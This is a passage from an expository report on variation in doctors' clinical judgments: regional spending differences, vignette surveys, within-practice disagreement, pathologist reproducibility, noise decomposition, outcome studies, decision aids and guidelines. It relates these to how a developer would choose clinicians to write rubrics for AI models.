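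Several likely explanations for the differences between doctors found no clear support. Neither the share of a doctor's patients covered by a fixed payment per head nor the share on Medicare made a clear difference. About 39% of doctors said that fear of a lawsuit had led them to intervene at least sometimes in the past year, but they were not reliably more likely to be cowboys or comforters. Only 9% admitted to intervening for financial reasons. Board certification, which doctors earn by examination, predicted less aggressive answers in the earlier version of the study, but in the published version the association was too weak to distinguish from chance.

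Cardiologists were 22 percentage points more likely than primary care physicians to see Patient A too often. This was the largest difference in the analysis, but it is weak evidence about the effect of specialty because the two groups had different patients and different guidelines.

Together, these characteristics accounted for 6% of the differences between doctors in whether they were cowboys, 4% for comforters and 16% for high-frequency visits. The researchers call what remains "beliefs". As in Wennberg's argument by elimination, the remainder also contains whatever the survey did not measure. Some doctors will have misread the case or ticked a box in haste. Others may have trained at hospitals with different habits, though that would be a source of their beliefs, not an alternative explanation. Still, the low figures are evidence against the idea that a doctor's pay or type of practice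 largely determines these recommendations.

### Sheiner's objection

Sheiner accepts that the vignettes arguably uncovered differences in practice style, but questions whether those differences cause differences in spending. Doctors in areas with many sick patients may get used to doing more, but the illness would raise spending there anyway. Better practice may also be more common in places with high social capital, where people tend to be healthier. In both cases, the doctors' answers would predict spending that their practice style did not cause, and the published percentages would be too high.

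She also concedes that a habit of doing more for sick patients cannot justify a defibrillator for Patient B, who would be even less suitable for one if he were sicker. But she cites research showing that in areas where doctors do more inappropriate procedures, they also do more appropriate ones. Doctors who get used to intervening for sick patients who need it could become more willing to intervene for patients who don't. She suggests adding a vignette in which aggressive treatment is the right answer. The survey had none, so it cannot show whether cowboys give better care to patients who need intensive treatment.

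Cutler and colleagues reply that doctors in the poorest quarter of regions were, if anything, slightly less inclined to schedule early visits. Their results also held when they allowed for regional poverty and the share of black residents. Their best evidence is the movers study's finding that place effects were higher in regions with more cowboy cardiologists. But that study also attributed a large share of the variation to patients, so some of what the vignettes seem to explain probably reflects sicker populations. The 62% is better read as a measure of how well doctors' opinions predict regional spending than as the share they cause.

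The objection matters much less for the disagreement itself, because the cardiologists gave different answers about the same Patient B, whatever their reasons. Differences in local illness could distort the answers only if doctors filled gaps in the case with details from their own patients. A cardiologist in a poor city might then picture a frailer man than one in a rich suburb would. A short written case always leaves some room for this.

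### What doctors say and what they do

Doctors' answers to a questionnaire may differ from what they do in practice, where they deal with anxious families, full wards and billing. Cutler and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which answers to vignettes predicted real behaviour. In one from 1997, doctors' reports of how readily they ordered tests predicted how often people in their area had coronary angiography. John Peabody's group compared vignettes with visits by actors trained to play patients and with medical records. Cutler and colleagues did not have permission to link the answers in their own survey to the doctors' Medicare bills, so they could compare stated with actual practice only by region.

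The study assumes that doctors' answers are "all in", meaning that a doctor who recommends frequent visits has already taken account of fees, colleagues and the appointment book. Doctors might instead have answered as they would in an examination. The all-in assumption fits the finding that details of payment and practice added little to the prediction of spending. Many of the answers on palliative care and defibrillators also went against the guideline, which suggests that doctors weren't answering as they would in an examination.

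However, Medicare does not cover a defibrillator in heart failure as severe as Patient B's, so the 62% of cardiologists who would usually recommend one could hardly have acted on that opinion for Medicare patients.

If the all-in assumption is right, the answers also measure standards imperfectly, because what doctors say they would do differs slightly from what they think good care requires. A cardiologist with no free appointments might say 12 months while thinking 6 months ideal. A clinician who writes a rubric for an AI model decides what good care requires but, like the surveyed doctors, works from a written case and has no beds to fill. The vignette answers are therefore closer than any treatment rate to what a rubric would contain.

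### An old survey and small regional samples

The answers date from the time of the 2005 guideline, and treatment of heart failure has changed since then, so the share of cardiologists who favour a defibrillator may no longer be 62%. Disagreement of this kind can shrink quickly once hospitals track whether patients get the recommended care, as it did for beta-blockers after heart attacks. Doctors are less likely to have reached agreement on how often to see a stable patient, because the guideline allowed a threefold range.

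Later vignette studies have mostly addressed narrower questions. Lutfey, Gerstenberger and McKinlay (2012), in *Physician Styles of Patient Management as a Potential Source of Disparities*, gave primary care physicians in North and South Carolina a case of coronary heart disease. They used a factorial experiment, systematically varying details of the case to see which ones changed the doctors' answers. They grouped the doctors by how they managed the patient overall instead of by single decisions, which avoids judging a doctor on one test or one drug.

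*Relative importance and interactions of factors influencing low-value care provision* uses a similar design to study how Swedish primary care physicians decide on treatments that do patients little good. Each doctor answers several vignettes, so the researchers can compare one doctor's decisions across cases, which the American survey allowed for only a few doctors. Swedish health centres get 60% to 95% of their provider fees as a fixed payment per patient, so their doctors have less to gain from each extra service than most American doctors do. Neither study repeats the heart failure cases, so they can't show whether that disagreement has narrowed.

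The American survey's other weakness is its small regional samples. The 74 regions averaged 5.6 cardiologists and 7.7 primary care physicians each. Even if exactly 24% of doctors in every region were cowboys, the share in a sample of 13 doctors would typically miss 24% by about 12 percentage points (√(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 13) ≈ 0.12). The observed shares had a standard deviation of 15 points. The researchers' own test confirms that the regions differed by more than chance, but much of the apparent difference between any two regions is due to chance.

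Such noisy measures would normally predict poorly, and Cutler and colleagues are surprised at how well a handful of doctors predicts a whole region's spending. They point out that noise tends to weaken an association, so the true one may be stronger. The sample may also have improved the prediction. The primary care survey deliberately included extra doctors from two cities known for low-intensity care (Minneapolis and Rochester, New York) and two known for high-intensity care (Manhattan and Miami). Regions with more surveyed doctors counted for more in the analysis, so these four cities had extra influence. The researchers report that the pattern held when they weighted regions by population instead, and when they dropped regions with fewer than eight doctors.

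After removing the part due to chance, the spread between regions in the share of cowboys is about 9 points (√(0.15² − 0.12²)), a rough figure because the samples varied in size. Differences between regions therefore account for about 5% of the variance between individual doctors (0.09² ÷ (0.24 × 0.76)). The other 95% is between doctors in the same region, who would disagree about whether to treat Patients B and C intensively almost as often as doctors from opposite ends of the country.

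## How far doctors in the same place differ, and how far one doctor differs from day to day

In the American survey, most of the disagreement over Patients B and C was between doctors in the same region, so regional averages don't show it. An AI developer who hires one surgeon to write a rubric gets that surgeon's standards, which are hard to infer from the local average.

### Spending inside a region

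In 2009, members of the US House of Representatives asked for a study of whether Medicare should adjust its payments to doctors and hospitals according to the quality and cost of care in their region. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government on health, published its findings in *Variation in Health Care Spending* (2013).

The committee confirmed that regional differences are real. Regions that were expensive for Medicare in 1992 were still expensive in 2010. But it also found large differences within regions. In the quarter of HRRs with the widest internal gaps, Medicare spent at least 36% more per patient in the most expensive hospital service area than in the cheapest. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, because these areas can be small. The committee also found high-spending hospitals in low-spending regions, and the reverse.

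Privacy concerns kept the committee from studying individual doctors in Medicare's files, but it had data from a private insurer, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts. Specialists in the same group practice differed from each other as much as specialists across the state did. The local supply of beds and equipment probably doesn't explain these differences, since colleagues in one practice mostly share it.

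Partners HealthCare, a Massachusetts hospital group, compared six primary care physicians in one practice on nine measures, such as diabetes control, orders for imaging and hospital admissions. Each was above average on some measures and below average on others, so the six did not divide neatly into heavy and light users of care.

The committee advised Congress against adjusting payments by region, because doctors would be rewarded or penalised for their region's performance even when their own was different. Because practitioners and organisations make most health care decisions, it concluded that payment should target whoever makes the decision.

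Spending is still an imprecise guide to what doctors think. The committee estimates that the variance in Medicare spending between HRRs would fall by 73% if regions did not differ in post-acute care, such as nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay, but by only 14% if they did not differ in procedures. Disagreements about surgery therefore have little effect on the variation in spending.

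### Fourteen decisions with settled guidelines

Zirui Song, Kannan and colleagues (2022) compared individual doctors in *Physician Practice Pattern Variations in Common Clinical Scenarios*. (A different Song's group followed Medicare patients who moved.) They used private insurance claims from 2016 to 2019 for 8,788 specialists in five unnamed US metropolitan areas. For each of seven specialties, they chose two decisions where guidelines and evidence can distinguish better care from worse, at least on average. They left out doctors with fewer than 10 relevant patients, ranked the rest within each area and divided them into fifths.

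The table shows seven of the 14 decisions for one area in the south central United States. The ratios and gaps are calculated from the researchers' averages.

| Decision | Fifth of doctors with the most appropriate care | Fifth with the least appropriate care | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthroscopy (keyhole joint surgery) for newly diagnosed hip or knee arthritis | 2.4% | 30.4% | 12.7 | 28 |
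| Physical therapy before a planned hip or knee replacement | 44.6% | 7.7% | 5.8 | 37 |
| Caesarean delivery in low-risk pregnancies | 16.5% | 59.1% | 3.6 | 43 |
| Spinal fusion (joining bones of the spine) for low back pain | 22.5% | 79.2% | 3.5 | 57 |
| Endoscopy for acid reflux without alarming symptoms | 15.6% | 31.1% | 2.0 | 16 |
| Statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) for coronary artery disease | 67.7% | 36.7% | 1.8 | 31 |
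| Kidney function test for patients with diabetes | 93.2% | 69.8% | 1.3 | 23 |

Across all 14 decisions and five areas, the ratio between the rates for the top and bottom fifths of doctors ranges from 1.3 to 13. This ratio can be misleading because it is largest for things the best doctors hardly ever do. The ratio for arthroscopy is seven times the ratio for statins, but the gap in percentage points is slightly wider for statins.

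Surgeons within the same area differ much more than the areas do. Among the middle fifth of surgeons, the arthroscopy rate ranged only from 9.9% to 13.0% across the five areas. Within each area, the gap between the highest and lowest fifths was 23 to 28 percentage points. A researcher who compared only the areas' typical surgeons would conclude that orthopaedic surgeons largely agree about arthroscopy.

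Some of the gap between the extreme fifths is luck, because an unusual run of patients can put a doctor in the top or bottom fifth. Song and colleagues measured this with reliability, the share of the observed variation that reflects real differences between doctors. Reliability averaged more than 0.7 for nearly every decision and area. If it is 0.8, about a fifth of the gap is chance, so a gap of 28 points would be about 22 without it.

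Illness explains little of the remaining variation, as far as the claims show. Adjusting for patients' age, sex, recorded diagnoses, and neighbourhood income and education hardly changed the gaps. But the claims don't record how bad a patient's symptoms were or which drugs the patient can't tolerate. Patients also choose their specialists, or their family doctors choose for them, and someone who wants an operation may look for a surgeon known for operating. Song and colleagues therefore advise caution in comparing individual doctors.

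As with beta-blockers, cardiologists whose patients mostly go without statins probably don't oppose the drugs. Some patients may not fill the prescription, and primary care physicians also influence the figure. Operations are stronger evidence of what a doctor believes, because a surgeon has to decide to do them. Randomised trials have found no benefit from arthroscopy in patients like these, yet surgeons in the highest fifth operated on 26% to 31% of them within a year. Some may do so because they are paid for each operation, but a surgeon who didn't believe in the operation at all would find it hard to recommend it so often.

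In the one area where Song and colleagues knew which organisation each doctor belonged to, doctors in the same organisation differed from one another more than the organisations' averages did. Like the Massachusetts data, this suggests that choosing a rubric's author from a respected institution does little to determine the author's views.

### Patients who get whichever doctor is on shift

Emergency department patients usually see whichever doctor is free instead of choosing one, so assignment is close to random, as it was for the radiologists' X-rays. Doctors in the same department also share beds, equipment and managers, so differences between them are unlikely to come from local supply.

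Barnett, Olenski and Jena used this near-random assignment in *Opioid-Prescribing Patterns of Emergency Physicians and Risk of Long-Term Use* (2017) to study opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction. They looked at Medicare patients who had not received an opioid prescription in the previous six months, and ranked emergency doctors within each hospital by how often they prescribed opioids to these patients. The top quarter of doctors prescribed them to 24.1% of patients and the bottom quarter to 7.3%, although both groups saw patients with similar diagnoses.

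Near-random assignment also makes it easier to compare patients' later outcomes. Over the next 12 months, 1.51% of patients who had seen a high prescriber became long-term opioid users, compared with 1.16% of those who had seen a low prescriber. High prescribers gave opioids to 16.8 more patients in every 100, and 0.35 more became long-term users, which is one extra long-term user for every 48 extra prescriptions. *Opioid Prescription Patterns for Discharged Patients from the Emergency Department*, a later paper, repeats the one-in-48 figure but cautions that the earlier study can't establish cause. High prescribers may differ from their colleagues in other ways that matter, such as the advice they give about pain.

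Emergency doctors also differ over whom to admit to hospital. *Wide Variability Seen Among ED Clinicians for Hospital Admissions*, in Physician's Weekly, describes a study by Stephen Coussens and colleagues of 2,098 clinicians and 2.1 million patients in 105 emergency departments. Within the same department, clinicians at the 10th percentile admitted 32.6% of patients with chest pain, and those at the 90th percentile admitted 56.6%. Clinicians who admitted more did not have patients in worse prior health, as one would expect if patients were assigned to clinicians almost at random.

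Death rates were the same whether the clinician admitted many patients or few. Patients admitted by the high admitters were more likely to go home within 24 hours (31.0% versus 24.8%), so some of them probably did not need to be admitted. But a clinician who struggles to tell dangerous chest pain from harmless pain may be right to admit more people, like the less-skilled radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia.

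The difference between two clinicians' admission rates is also only a lower limit on how often they disagree. Suppose both see the same 100 patients with chest pain, and one admits 33 and the other 57. They disagree on 24 patients if the second admits everyone the first does and 24 more, and on 90 if they admit entirely different people. Hospital records can't show where in this range a real pair falls, because normally only one clinician decides whether to admit each patient.

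Hospitals also differ widely in how often they admit emergency patients. The University of York's *York study reveals unexplained variations in emergency hospital admission rates across England* (2026) describes an analysis of 15,201,063 emergency visits in 2024 and 2025, about a quarter of which ended in admission. Patients' health, local geography and general practice services explained only 22% of the variation in admission rates. After adjustment, the rates still ranged from 2% to 42%.

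The university calls these regional differences, but the study appears to compare hospitals. What looks like an earlier version, *Variation in admissions from hospital emergency departments in the English NHS*, also compared hospitals. It covered 13.9 million visits in 2018–19 and found adjusted admission rates from 12% to 35%. Both ranges use only the highest and lowest rates, so they don't show that hospitals have moved further apart.

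The unexplained 78% also doesn't measure doctors' disagreement, because a hospital's admission rate depends on its free beds and on whether people with minor problems can go to an urgent care centre nearby. These are hospital averages, so they would hide a difference like the one between Coussens's clinicians, who worked side by side.

### Knowledge and personality explain little

Researchers have had little success in predicting which doctors will use more services than their colleagues. *The Hidden Influences*, a 2025 study, compared 146 physicians' use of services such as CT and MRI scans with the characteristics of the doctors, their practices and their patients. Patients' characteristics explained 18.9% of the variation, practices' characteristics 10.2%, and the doctors' own demographic and job details 6.0%. Personality questionnaires, which covered how stressful the doctor found uncertainty,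 among other things, explained about 2.3% more. Well over half of the variation remained unexplained.

A 2026 study of 7,089 internists (doctors who specialise in adult medicine) suggests that greater medical knowledge brings doctors only a little closer together. The rate of low-value care, which does patients little or no good, was 31.0% for doctors with low knowledge scores and 28.6% for those with high scores, a difference of 2.4 points, or about 8%. Song and colleagues used a different measure, so the results can't be compared exactly, but they found gaps of 10 or more points between doctors in the same specialty and city for every decision in the table. A developer who chose a rubric's author by exam results would probably get someone slightly less inclined to provide low-value care, but couldn't use those results to predict how that person would treat a particular patient.

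### The same biopsy, twice

These comparisons treat each doctor as practising consistently. Researchers can check this by giving the same doctor the same case twice. Breast biopsies suit this test because pathologists diagnose them from a slide of tissue that does not change between readings.

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 US pathologists, who each read 60 slides, with the consensus of three experts. The pathologists matched the experts in 75% of readings overall, with 96% agreement for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancer. Atypia raises a woman's risk of breast cancer, so the diagnosis can lead to closer monitoring, surgery or preventive drugs.

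Jackson, Frederick and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, had 49 of the pathologists reread the same 60 slides at least nine months later. The table shows how often a pathologist's second reading matched the first, and how often two pathologists agreed.

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Two different pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 79% |
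| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign, without atypia | 84% | 77% |

Pathologists agreed with themselves only a little more often than with each other. For atypia, two pathologists disagreed 57% of the time, and one pathologist reading the same case twice disagreed with their first reading 47% of the time. By this rough comparison, about four-fifths of the disagreement between colleagues would remain even if they all had the same habits and training, because each of them is so unsure.

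The study probably overstates how often pathologists would change their minds at work. They had one slide per case, couldn't ask a colleague for a second opinion, and saw more difficult cases than usual. They were also only interpreting slides, not recommending treatment. A surgeon who has favoured early prostate operations for 20 years may well give the same advice nine months later. These studies offer no comparable evidence on how much a doctor's written criteria would change from month to month.

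### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted differences between judgments that ought to be the same. They divide it into three parts. Level noise is a steady difference in severity between judges, such as when some doctors generally treat more than others. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges react to particular cases. Occasion noise is the difference between one judge's answers to the same case at different times. Dlugos and colleagues (2025) surveyed the existing research on noise in medical decisions in a scoping review. Other researchers have measured noise among people who grade AI answers.

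The invented example below shows all three. Two emergency doctors, Dunn and Ellis, each decide how many opioid tablets to prescribe for the same two patients. They do this once on a Monday and again on a Friday some months later, when they have forgotten their first answers.

| | Broken wrist, Monday | Broken wrist, Friday | Back pain, Monday | Back pain, Friday | Doctor's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
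| Dunn | 14 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| Ellis | 12 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Dunn prescribes 8 more tablets than Ellis on average, which is level noise. The gap is 2 tablets for the broken wrist and 14 for the back pain, because Ellis thinks opioids suit broken bones but not bad backs. This variation in the gap is pattern noise. Each doctor's two prescriptions for the same patient also differ by 2 tablets, which is occasion noise.

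Statisticians add the three parts as squares:

total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Each doctor's average is 4 tablets from the overall average of 12, so level noise is 4. After adjusting for that, each doctor is still 3 tablets from the number expected for a particular patient, and each prescription is 1 tablet from that doctor's usual number for that patient. The squares of these differences add up to 16 + 9 + 1 = 26, and the square root of 26 is about 5 tablets.

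Most of the evidence about doctors in the same place captures only level noise, because it compares averages over many patients, such as a doctor's opioid rate or admission rate. Averaging largely cancels out occasion noise and hides pattern noise. If Ellis had prescribed as many tablets as Dunn overall but given them all to the patient with the broken wrist, their averages would be identical. In one small example, the six physicians at Partners HealthCare each did well on some measures and badly on others, which one overall figure would miss.

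Calling these differences "noise" also assumes that the judgments ought to match. Differences in skill, like those among the radiologists, can justify some of what looks like level noise, but they are a much weaker justification for occasion noise. A pathologist who reads one slide as atypia in March and as benign in December has the same training both times, and at least one of the readings is wrong.

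Asking the same doctor again reduces only one of the three parts, occasion noise. Suppose a developer asks Dunn to judge each patient twice and averages the two answers. Occasion noise² falls from 1 to 0.5, but the total falls only from 26 to 25.5, because Dunn's general generosity and his view of back pain are the same both times. Averaging the answers of two doctors picked at random from a large group like Dunn and Ellis would halve the total to 13. For a diagnosis like atypia, where one pathologist's two readings differ nearly as often as two pathologists' readings do, a second look by the same person would help almost as much as a look by someone else.

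## Can justified differences be told from unjustified ones?

The Dartmouth group and its critics also disagree about how many of the differences that doctors cause are justified. Researchers have tried to settle this by comparing patients' outcomes, having experts judge individual treatments, seeing what patients choose once they know the options, and checking practice against guidelines. Each approach works for only some kinds of care.

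### Survival in high-spending regions

If extra care is justified, the people who get it should do better. In *The Implications of Regional Variations in Medicare Spending. Part 2*, Fisher (2003) and other Dartmouth Atlas researchers tested this across the 306 HRRs. They followed Medicare patients hospitalized between 1993 and 1995, including 614,503 with a hip fracture, 195,429 with colorectal cancer and 159,393 with a heart attack. They also followed 18,190 people from a general survey of Medicare patients.

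Fisher's team assigned each patient the spending level of their home region, because the sickest patients tend to cost the most and die the soonest, so comparing each patient's own spending with survival would be misleading. They measured a region's spending level by what Medicare spent there on people near the end of life, the Dartmouth group's usual indicator of local practice. The patients were similar in health at the start, but those in higher-spending regions received 60% more care.

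| Group | Change in risk of death for each 10% more regional spending | Likely range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | +0.3% | −0.1% to +0.6% |
| Colorectal cancer | +1.2% | +0.4% to +1.9% |
| Heart attack | +0.7% | +0.1% to +1.4% |
| General survey | +1% | −1% to +3% |

The figures cover deaths over five years, and none shows a benefit from higher spending. A region that spends 60% more than another is about five successive 10% increases above it, so a colorectal cancer patient there would have about a 6% higher risk of death. People in high-spending regions also lost physical abilities just as fast and were not consistently more satisfied with their care.

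The slightly higher death rates could mean that the extra care did harm, or that patients in high-spending regions were sicker in ways the team could not measure. Unmeasured illness could also hide a benefit from that care. To rule out such differences in illness, researchers need to compare patients who get more or less care by chance.

### The ambulance that happens to come

Doyle, Graves and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Returns to Hospital Care*, studied patients taken to hospital by ambulance. Many US communities have several ambulance companies, which favour different hospitals, and which company collects a patient often depends on a rota or on who is free. An official study of the ZIP code around Bellevue, a public hospital in New York, found that fire department ambulances took 61% of the patients they collected there to Bellevue, while private ambulances took 25%. Two neighbours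 with the same emergency can therefore end up in different hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health.

The economists studied 351,701 Medicare patients whom ambulances took to hospital between 2002 and 2010. They included only 29 conditions that people can't put off treating, such as strokes and broken hips. They identified these conditions by the share of admissions that fell on a weekend, which should be about two-sevenths if nobody waits until Monday.

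They then sorted the patients into four groups by how much their ambulance company's usual hospitals cost Medicare. Predicted one-year mortality, based on age, diagnoses and other characteristics, was about 33% in each group, so the groups seem to have been equally sick.

When a company took its other patients to hospitals that cost 10% more, a given patient went to one that cost about 1.66% more on average. The effect of hospital spending is the difference in deaths divided by this difference in cost. The economists' estimates imply that such a patient's risk of dying within a year was about 0.31 percentage points lower, so:

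0.31 ÷ 1.66 ≈ 0.19 points for each 1% of extra spending

A 10% increase in hospital spending would therefore lower one-year mortality by about 1.9 points, from an average of 36.4%, though the plausible range is wide, from roughly 0.8 to 3 points. Comparing the same patients without using the ambulance companies gives a fall of only 0.2 points, probably in part because costlier hospitals attract patients who are sicker in ways the billing records don't show.

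The economists checked the result in New York State by comparing people who lived near each other but on opposite sides of an ambulance district boundary. Patients on the side with costlier hospitals were again more likely to survive.

### How both results can be true

The two studies differ more in how they measure spending than in which patients they cover. The conditions partly overlap, since hip fractures and heart attacks make up about a quarter of Doyle and colleagues' sample and are two of Fisher's groups. Doyle and colleagues measured what Medicare paid for the hospital's care in an emergency. Fisher measured how intensively a whole region treats people near death, which also reflects repeat admissions and specialist visits. The first part of the Dartmouth study, as quoted by the website Healthcare Economist, attributes the regional differences largely to a "more inpatient-based and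 specialist-oriented pattern of practice", with no better quality or access.

Suppose that emergency care in a high-spending region saves 10 more lives per 1,000 patients than in a low-spending region. Over the next five years, the high-spending region's patients spend more days in hospital, where infections and complications kill 10 more per 1,000. A study of emergency care alone would find a benefit from the higher spending, but a study of all the region's care over those five years would find no net benefit.

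The comparisons also differ in scale. Doyle and colleagues compared hospitals that serve the same ZIP code. Because any region can contain both costly and cheap hospitals, real differences between them may largely cancel out in regional averages. The benefit of extra spending may also shrink as spending rises. In *Do High-Cost Hospitals Deliver Better Care?*, an earlier version of the ambulance study, Doyle, Graves and colleagues (2012) found diminishing returns to both hospital spending and intensity of treatment. In the published version, 38.0% of patients died within a year in the group of ambulance companies with the cheapest hospitals, compared with 36.6% and 35.1% in the next two groups and 36.2% in the group with the costliest.

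Hidden illness may still account for part of Fisher's result. Doyle and colleagues cite an earlier study by Doyle of people who fell ill in Florida, in which tourists had substantially lower death rates in areas that spent more. Tourists are a useful comparison because they are more alike from place to place than residents and have little influence on how local hospitals practise.

For emergencies, the ambulance study is the better evidence because chance played a large part in which hospital treated each patient. It suggests that some of the extra hospital spending saves lives. The paper cautions against applying its results to chronic conditions, where most supply-sensitive care occurs. For those conditions, Fisher's finding of no benefit still stands, though unmeasured differences in illness leave some doubt, and it agrees with what Song's group found among people who moved.

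Even with a reliable estimate of the benefit, whether the care is justified depends on the value placed on a year of life. Doyle and colleagues calculate that extending a life by at least a year cost Medicare about $80,000. They compare this with the usual benchmarks of $100,000 to $200,000 for a year of life, which make the spending worthwhile. Someone who set the benchmark at $50,000 could accept the same data and call the care wasteful.

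### Judging treatments one at a time

An appropriateness review assesses whether each patient had a good reason for a treatment. In the method developed at RAND, a US research institute, a panel of expert doctors rates the possible reasons for a procedure. Reviewers then read patients' records and match each case to a rating.

Chassin, Kosecoff and colleagues (1987), in *Does Inappropriate Use Explain Geographic Variations in the Use of Health Care Services?*, applied it in areas with high, average and low rates of three procedures: coronary angiography, carotid endarterectomy (surgery to clear the neck arteries) and endoscopy of the upper digestive tract. They drew random samples of Medicare patients who had one of the procedures in 1981.

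Inappropriate procedures explain only part of the difference in angiography rates. The high-rate area did angiography 2.3 times as often as the low-rate area, and 72% of its procedures were appropriate, compared with 81% in the low-rate area. If the low-rate area did 100 angiographies, the high-rate area would do 230 for the same number of people. About 81 and 166 of these would be appropriate. If both areas stopped doing the inappropriate ones, the high-rate area would still do about twice as many.

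Chassin and colleagues conclude that differences in appropriateness cannot explain the geographic differences in rates. An area's rate is therefore weak evidence of whether its care is good or bad. They did find that 17% of angiographies, 32% of carotid operations and 17% of endoscopies were inappropriate. In *How Coronary Angiography is Used* (1987), a companion paper, the most common inappropriate angiographies were in patients who had no chest pain and had not had an exercise test first.

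The study covered only people who had a procedure, so it could not identify people who needed one and went without. In the example, the low-rate area did 85 fewer appropriate angiographies, and the reviewers could not tell whether its residents were healthier, had declined the test or had never heard of it.

Guadagnoli, Landrum and Normand (2001) avoided this problem by classifying patients whether or not they had the procedure. They studied 44,294 Medicare patients in 95 HRRs who were hospitalized with a heart attack in 1994 or 1995. Regions differed least in treating patients who were unsuitable for angiography, though the gap between high-rate and low-rate regions was still 16.3 percentage points. The gaps were larger, and similar in size, for patients who clearly needed the test, those for whom it was appropriate but not necessary, and those for whom its value was uncertain.

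The researchers then calculated how much of the overall gap each group of patients accounted for. The gap shrank to 10.8 points when they adjusted for variation among patients whose test was optional or of uncertain value. It stayed high when they adjusted for underuse in patients who needed the test, or for overuse in patients who were unsuitable. Most of the variation therefore arose among patients for whom the criteria permitted either choice. Doctors who choose differently for these patients may have different standards, but an appropriateness review cannot show which of them is right.

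Expert panels' ratings are also opinions, like a committee's rubric. One expert sometimes rates a reason near the bottom of the scale while another rates the same reason near the top.

### What patients choose when they know the options

For preference-sensitive care, the Dartmouth group holds that the right rate is the one informed patients would choose. The actual rate can be very far from that. The Dartmouth Atlas describes a reporter's visit to Rapid City, the region with almost no breast-sparing surgery. She found that the surgeon who did nearly all the region's breast cancer operations strongly favoured mastectomy and did not offer breast-sparing surgery. Some of these women might have chosen mastectomy even if they had been offered both.

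To measure what happens when patients do choose, researchers randomly give some a decision aid and others usual care, then compare their decisions. If fewer patients given the aid have surgery, the difference is an estimate of how much of the usual rate came from doctors' preferences or patients' misunderstandings.

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) is the latest edition of a review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. People who used a decision aid were 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values (range 44% to 113%). They scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests and were 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. They regretted their decisions about as much as other patients did.

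In the 2024 review, the option that patients chose is a secondary outcome, and the main findings are about the quality of decisions. The best-known figure on surgery comes from an earlier edition, in which Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2014) combined 15 trials and found that 21% fewer people chose major elective surgery after using a decision aid (range 7% to 32%). Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) again found a reduction in the next edition.

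Other reviews are less clear. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023) found that patients given decision support were only 3% less likely to choose the invasive treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were still about twice as likely to make a good-quality decision. The effect on treatment choice depended on the type of surgery. *Current Status and Future Prospects for Shared Decision Making*, a review of research on knee replacement, reports that two studies found 14% to 38% fewer operations and another found no significant reduction.

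Wennberg's view that informed patients usually choose less surgery therefore looks less certain than it did when the prostate surgery rate fell by 40% in Denver and Seattle. But a small average effect does not prove that surgeons' opinions have little influence. In the invented example below, each town has 100 people who could have an operation.

| | Operations in usual care | Operations after a decision aid |
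|---|---|---|
| Town where surgeons favour operating | 60 | 43 |
| Town where surgeons prefer to wait | 30 | 44 |
| Both towns | 90 | 87 |

The total falls by 3%, as in Cheng and colleagues' review, even though surgeons' opinions caused the entire gap between the towns. If patients' values had caused the gap, it would have remained after patients were better informed. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a trial that pools its sites. They would have to run the same trial in high-rate and low-rate regions and see whether the rates converge.

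The trials may also underestimate the shift. Cochrane counts guideline summaries and general information as usual care, so some patients in the comparison groups already knew more than ordinary patients do. The Dartmouth Atlas acknowledges that nobody knew what the lasting demand for surgery would be if every patient used a decision aid, because no health system had tried it on that scale.

### Where guidelines help and where they don't

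Guidelines are most useful for effective care, where trials have settled what to do. They can also reveal mistakes that a comparison of regions could miss because most doctors make them, such as recommending a defibrillator for Patient B in the vignette survey.

For preference-sensitive care, a good guideline can list the acceptable options but must leave the choice to the patient. For supply-sensitive care, it often makes no definite recommendation, or allows a range as wide as the one for Patient A's check-ups.

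Harrison, Hinchcliff and colleagues (2020), in *Can feedback approaches reduce unwarranted clinical variation?*, point out that methods for detecting variation are well established, but those for deciding which variation is unwarranted are strongly debated. They cite a 2017 review that found the decision hardest where patients' preferences matter or the evidence is mixed, which is also where guidelines are least definite.

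Doctors in one place may practise alike even without a firm guideline. Groenewoud and colleagues describe a theory of local standards that tries to explain why. According to the theory, doctors want their colleagues' approval, recruit people who think as they do, and adapt to the same payment rules. Agreement within a hospital is therefore weak evidence that its doctors have found the right answer.

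Harrison and colleagues reviewed 27 publications on giving clinicians feedback about their own practice. Feedback was associated with less overuse of tests and treatments and closer adherence to guidelines. If a difference disappears once doctors see their own figures, as it did with tonsillectomy in Morrisville, it probably didn't come from a considered disagreement. But many of the studies only compared practice before and after the feedback, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

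### Capacity, evidence and agency

Jean-Frederic Levesque and Kim Sutherland, two health researchers in Australia, have tried to combine these considerations. Levesque and Sutherland (2022), in *From data to practice change*, define unwarranted variation much as the Dartmouth group does, but add that care should be in proportion to the evidence and to patients' needs. Their framework, first published in 2019, asks about three things:

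- Agency: does the treatment serve the patient's interests or the provider's?
- Evidence: how should one interpret the difference when evidence and practice are still changing?
- Capacity: does the difference come from an individual clinician or from fixed limits on the organisation?

The Rapid City surgeon fails on agency because his patients never heard about an option that many women prefer. If a hospital adopts a new treatment a year after its neighbours, the cause may just be the normal delay in the spread of new evidence. A cardiologist whose hospital has no catheterization laboratory has a capacity problem, and changing his opinion would not help his patients. The question about capacity is especially useful for judging how far clinical standards diverge, because it separates what doctors believe from what they can do.

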